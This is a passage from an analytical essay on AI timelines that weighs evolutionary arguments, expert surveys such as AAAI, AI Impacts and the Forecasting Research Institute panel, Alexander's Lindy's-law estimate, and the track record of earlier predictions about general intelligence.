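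Animals outside our own ancestry provide evidence that depends less on this dispute. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved good memories and tool use, and so have crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Observers could exist without clever octopuses, so if clever animals were extremely unlikely to evolve, we wouldn't expect to find several separate cases on one planet.

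This evidence has limits. In slides on the same subject, Shulman notes that the step from a crow's or chimpanzee's intelligence to a human's may still have been very hard. The common ancestor's nervous system may also have been unusually easy to extend. Even if such nervous systems are rare, observers would still find that one had evolved on their own planet.

Human intelligence evolved within about five million years of our ancestors' split from those of chimpanzees, which gives some reason to doubt that the last step was so hard. If that step had required enormous luck, it could have happened at any time in the next several hundred million years, while the Earth remains habitable, and most observers would find that it had taken much longer. But animals as clever as chimpanzees may have existed long before the split, so we don't know how long the step took.

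Observer selection does not affect the possibility claim, because even a very lucky process shows that matter can become intelligent. But it weakens the argument that engineers will soon succeed because blind evolution did. It also makes the estimate of 10^41 operations less reliable, because if the Earth was one success among a trillion failures, a developer who copied evolution should expect to repeat the whole process about a trillion times.

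### Evolution or a lifetime

It isn't clear whether pretraining should be compared with evolution or with a childhood. Zador suggests that training a network resembles both about equally. In animals, evolution shapes the brain over many generations and learning adjusts it within a single life. Training a network from random weights has to accomplish both, so he thinks "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning". On this view, comparing a child's tens of millions of words with a model's trillions exaggerates how much more efficiently the child learns, because much of the learning had already happened during the evolution of the child's ancestors.

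A pretrained model also resembles what evolution gives a child in that it can learn some things from a few examples. However, pretraining adjusts individual connections directly, as learning does in the brain, while evolution has to pass its results through a genome. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, or 1,300 times as much as the human genome. It can therefore store a huge number of particular facts that evolution couldn't have given a child.

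Neither comparison accounts for the content of the models' training data. Transformer describes the models as "trained on the fruits of human learning". Evolution did not draw on human writing, and a child encounters only a small part of it.

Developers start from what people have already worked out, so they can succeed with far less computation than evolution used. But this also makes their success weaker evidence about what learning systems could discover without people, except in games like those AlphaZero mastered.

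Evolution also makes it harder to separate a learner's design from its data. A child's inductive biases are part of the brain's design, but natural selection shaped them through the successes and failures of generations of ancestors. Developers can't train on those lives, but they can try to find equally useful biases by experiment, as Turing proposed, or use more data to make up for their absence.

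## Expert surveys and past predictions

Comparisons with evolution don't settle whether machines need better starting structure, more data or just more computation. Several organisations have surveyed AI researchers. Some asked whether present approaches are enough for general intelligence, and others asked when machines will reach a demanding standard. A researcher can doubt present approaches and still expect machines to reach that standard soon, because someone may find a better approach.

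### Whether present approaches are enough

The best-known result comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to Fortune (2025), 76% of respondents agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

AAAI (2025) received 475 survey responses, about 20% from students. Two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% those on robots and other embodied systems. The 76% may therefore be a share of far fewer than 475 people. All the responses were given by spring 2025, before most of the progress of the last two years.

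The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. TechSpot reported the question more narrowly, as one about adding "more computing power and data". Suppose a researcher thinks that today's networks would become generally intelligent if they trained on well-written worked solutions. She could answer either way, depending on whether she counts such data as scaling up or as a new approach. The survey shows that many researchers doubted the scaling hypothesis, but it shows little about what they thought of the data claim.

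AAAI also asked how much of a system would have to be based on symbolic techniques for it to reach human-level reasoning, and 61.8% of respondents said at least half. That majority view is closer to Marcus's position than to Alexander's. However, only about 260 people chose to answer the questions on reasoning, and 79% of them said the topic was relevant to their own research.

A newer survey found more support for current methods. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 published AI researchers in early October 2026. Of these, 52.4% thought general intelligence needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they are enough. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the difference from AAAI's 76% doesn't show that researchers changed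 their minds.

Of Cybernews's 103 respondents, 23 thought general intelligence already existed, 45 expected it within five years, and 35 did neither. But 54 thought it needed a breakthrough. If none of those 54 were among the 23 who thought it already existed, at least 19 of them must have expected both the breakthrough and general intelligence within five years.

### When machines will match people

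AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed researchers since 2016. It asks when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round. The project collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the dates from each round:

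| Round | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. But the sample also changed in 2023, when the project began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two, as Katja Grace explains in *FAQ*, a post about the survey's methods. The long-term trend is also less clear than it appears in the table. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts already gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050.

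For the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, or 10%. The response rate for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) was 15%. In 2023, most groups that AI Impacts compared responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but people with strong views about AI may still have been more likely to reply. The 2024 sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses.

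The wording of the question changed the forecasts more than eight years of progress did. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers could also do every occupation. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), lists wording effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

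The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results of a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence as a system on sale to customers that

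- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and
- costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

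News reports often quote 2050 without the condition. Multiplying the two answers gives a rough chance of 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050, and 20% by 2039. The overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s, which is later than AI Impacts' date of 2042, even though AI Impacts' standard is stricter in some ways because it includes physical tasks. Neither date can therefore be taken as what experts believe about general intelligence itself.

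None of these surveys included a direct question about whether data limits present systems more than their design or size does. The institute's panel came closest, with a broader question about what might enable or block general intelligence by 2040. So the surveys can't show how many researchers accept the data claim.

### If a new idea is needed

Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that even if general intelligence needs a new paradigm, it may not be far off. He lists the main steps towards current language models, including modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. If nothing as important as the transformer has appeared for nine years, the best guess is that the next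 such advance is another nine years away.

One formula that gives his numbers is

P(the advance arrives within t years) = t / (a + t)

where a is the number of years since the last advance of that size:

| An advance as important as | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

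Alexander emphasises the 25% chance that the wait will end within three to five years, which is about as long as some supporters of language models expect general intelligence to take anyway. But the same formula gives a 25% chance that the wait will last more than 27 or 48 years.

He also considers two reasons for expecting a longer delay. Later discoveries may be harder because researchers have already made the easy ones, but he replies that the field now has far more researchers and will soon have help from AI. A new method may also take years to develop, just as ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. He answers that companies spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have. This reply assumes that a new method would need only computing power. A system that learned from its own actions, as Silver proposes, might also need realistic environments to practise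 in, which developers would have to build.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows how many ideas are missing. Suppose there are three, each as important as the transformer, and researchers look for them independently at the same time. The chance of finding all three within three years is 0.25³, or about 1.6%. By the formula, researchers would need about 35 years for an even chance of finding them all. Progress on one idea might help with the others, which would shorten the wait.

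The difficulty of the missing ideas is just as uncertain. Alexander's formula predicts when the next important advance will come, but that advance may not be the one that general intelligence requires. The result also depends on which events he counts. His list has a 43-year gap after a simple multi-layer network from 1967. If someone started instead from the 1950s, when researchers first tried to give machines common sense, the same rule would predict about 70 more years, though that estimate is no more reliable than his.

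His argument shows that general intelligence isn't necessarily far away, even if language models are not enough to reach it. At least some of the researchers in the Cybernews survey seem to agree. But we can't use his argument to estimate how long it will take, because that depends on what is missing, and the experts disagree about that.

### How earlier predictions turned out

In his 2022 exchange with Marcus, Alexander made five forecasts about language models that use deep learning:

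| Forecast | Probability | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a model will appear that Marcus admits is significantly better than those of 2022 | 97% | True in substance |
| Before 2030, a model will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and might for example beat a ten-year-old | 66% | Undecided |
| The first system that most people accept as generally intelligent will descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Too early to judge |
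| It will also not depend on a paradigm shift centred on symbolic systems that people deliberately add | 66% | Too early to judge |
| It will not involve any other paradigm shift either, apart from basics such as sensors and longer memory | 40% | Too early to judge |

The first forecast is not very informative, because Marcus agreed at the time that language models could still improve. The second may come true before the deadline. The best models did about as well as adults on Li and colleagues' everyday questions, so they might well beat a ten-year-old. But most people would still call mistakes like the one about fitting new tyres embarrassing.

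The other three forecasts come true only if most people agree that general intelligence exists, and people's standards may keep rising. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, says that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models generally intelligent, but he thinks they still cannot learn from experience (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*).

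Marcus accepted the last two forecasts as bets. He suggested that a paradigm shift would include a language model becoming just one part of a larger system with, for example, a memory for storing and retrieving symbolic statements. GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games look a little like such a memory, but they were ordinary text in a notation that Astra invented. Alexander's standard for the last forecast is generous, because it allows as much change as there was between 2015 and 2022, a period that included the invention of the transformer.

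Even a clear result would only modestly favour Marcus or Alexander. If general intelligence arrives after a paradigm shift, Marcus will have given that outcome 1.5 times the probability Alexander did (90% against 60%). If it arrives without one, Alexander will have given that outcome four times the probability Marcus did (40% against 10%).

Marcus would almost certainly have won his proposed bet about reasoning failures in GPT-4, which gave inconsistent answers to Vafa and colleagues' seating puzzles. But he later called it "a sucker bet" that Alexander had been wise to decline. Nobody can run his GPT-10 test, because no developer has built a GPT-10 that differs from GPT-3 only in size. Marcus also offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that general intelligence would not exist by 2029. Musk didn't reply, and the prediction is still unresolved.

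The institute's panel has already underestimated progress on at least one measure. METR, which tests AI models, estimates the longest software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so more than four fifths of the predicted increase had happened within three weeks. In another 2026 post, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute concludes that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

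Forecasts about mathematics may contain a similar error. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that its median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less, and another quarter at 81% or more. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported in November that AI systems had helped to prove one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, and that a computer had verified the proof. Mathematicians still need to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the Riemann hypothesis. If they do, the lowest forecasts will look much too cautious.

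Optimists have made serious mistakes too. The AI Forecast Ledger (2026), an unsigned website, tracks 11 prominent predictions and lists five as settled. Of those five, only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. Musk wrongly predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wrongly predicted that it would soon make radiologists obsolete. The site covers the "loudest" predictions, so its results don't fairly measure optimists' overall accuracy.

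### What expert opinion can add

Averaging experts' forecasts doesn't remove errors that they share. AI researchers read many of the same papers and see the same results, so a shared error is quite possible. An average also hides how much experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

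*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff know more about the newest models, but they also chose to work at an AI company and benefit if it succeeds.

Surveys are still useful for showing which claims informed people dispute. Researchers don't agree that scaling will be enough, or that general intelligence is many decades away, so neither companies nor critics can reasonably claim a consensus. But when experts disagree about how intelligence works, counting their votes can't show which theory is right. Organisers would learn more by asking for predictions that an experiment could soon test. For example, they could ask how much a particular network would improve if it trained on ten times as much text, or on the same amount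 of better text. Researchers could then run both experiments and see whose theory had predicted the results.
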